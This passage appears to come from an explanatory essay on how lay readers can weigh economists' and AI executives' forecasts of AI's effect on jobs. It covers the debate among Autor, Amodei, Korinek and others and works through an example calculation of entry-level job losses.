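In MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, Autor said that technology "automates, it complements and it creates new expertise and new work", and he doubted that human judgment, empathy and know-how would lose their economic value. His argument concerns the last of the three numbers. It is a strong reply to anyone who expects all work to disappear, but a weaker one to Amodei's forecast about junior jobs, because people usually gain judgment and know-how by doing those jobs. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared.

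In Korinek's 2024 model of an economy with AGI, productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. Gimbel co-wrote a 2025 Yale Budget Lab study which found that the mix of occupations had remained broadly stable. The two findings are compatible, since one is about what extremely capable AI would do and the other is about what AI has done so far. Listeners who ask only whether to worry will get opposite impressions from Korinek and Gimbel, but they can use both findings if they ask about each step of the arguments.

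"We Must Act Now" appeared two weeks after the Journal published the debate. Korinek, one of its organisers, said "we are driving in the fog". The signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Acemoglu, who also signed, said recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption.

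The statement doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, in which economists expected growth and unemployment to stay near their usual levels. The survey's main figures describe the typical economist's middle estimate, while the signatories were warning about what "may" happen. In the survey, economists who assumed rapid progress were far less sure of the outcome. Their median range for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 was 45.5% to 61%, and they saw a one-in-five chance that the true figure would fall outside it.

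Deferring to a different profession from the one LeCun chose, or to someone trained in both AI and economics, wouldn't remove the difficulty. Herbert Simon won both the Turing Award and the Nobel prize in economics. In 1965, before he had won either, he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was wrong about the machines' abilities, the part of the question to which the Turing Award would seem most relevant.

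### Where a lay reader still has to defer

A lay reader can check a forecast's arithmetic and see which steps the speaker skipped, but can't measure any of the three numbers without help.

Readers have to rely on organisations such as METR to learn what AI can do. They have some reason to, because outsiders have reanalysed METR's published results, and ErnestScribbler's check supports the growth rate. Claims about unreleased models still rest on Amodei's word, so his interests matter there. Those interests are mixed. In the 2025 interview he proposed taking perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models for the government to redistribute, and pointed out that this would cost him money.

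Readers also have to defer to labour economists on what has happened to jobs so far. It takes training and data to separate the effect of AI on young accountants from the effects of interest rates or the end of a hiring boom. Where studies conflict, as they do on young workers, readers can't settle the dispute and shouldn't rely on whichever study was in the news most recently.

Readers cannot settle how fast employers will hand work over to AI, or how much new work will appear, by deferring to experts, because the experts are divided and very unsure. Readers can still choose a range for each number. Suppose AI will be able to do between 80% and 100% of entry-level office work by 2030, employers will hand over between 20% and 60% of that, and between 20% and 70% of the work they hand over will not be replaced by new work. The loss of entry-level office work would then be between 3% and 42%.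 Amodei's 50% is a little above this range. Anyone who finds these ranges too cautious can say which one they would change and why.

A school-leaver doesn't need to know whether Amodei is exactly right, because an 18% cut in entry-level office jobs within a few years would already be a good reason to look carefully at which tasks a first job involves and whether it teaches anything that AI can't yet do. The forecast also doesn't specify which jobs would be cut, and the five measures of exposure differ on that.

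Some of these claims can soon be checked. McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". The headline rate will be public by the summer of 2027, although economists may still disagree about what caused any rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, says the institute plans to find out whose forecasts were most accurate. The institute can score the 2030 forecasts once that year's figures are published, and by then Amodei's five years will also have passed.
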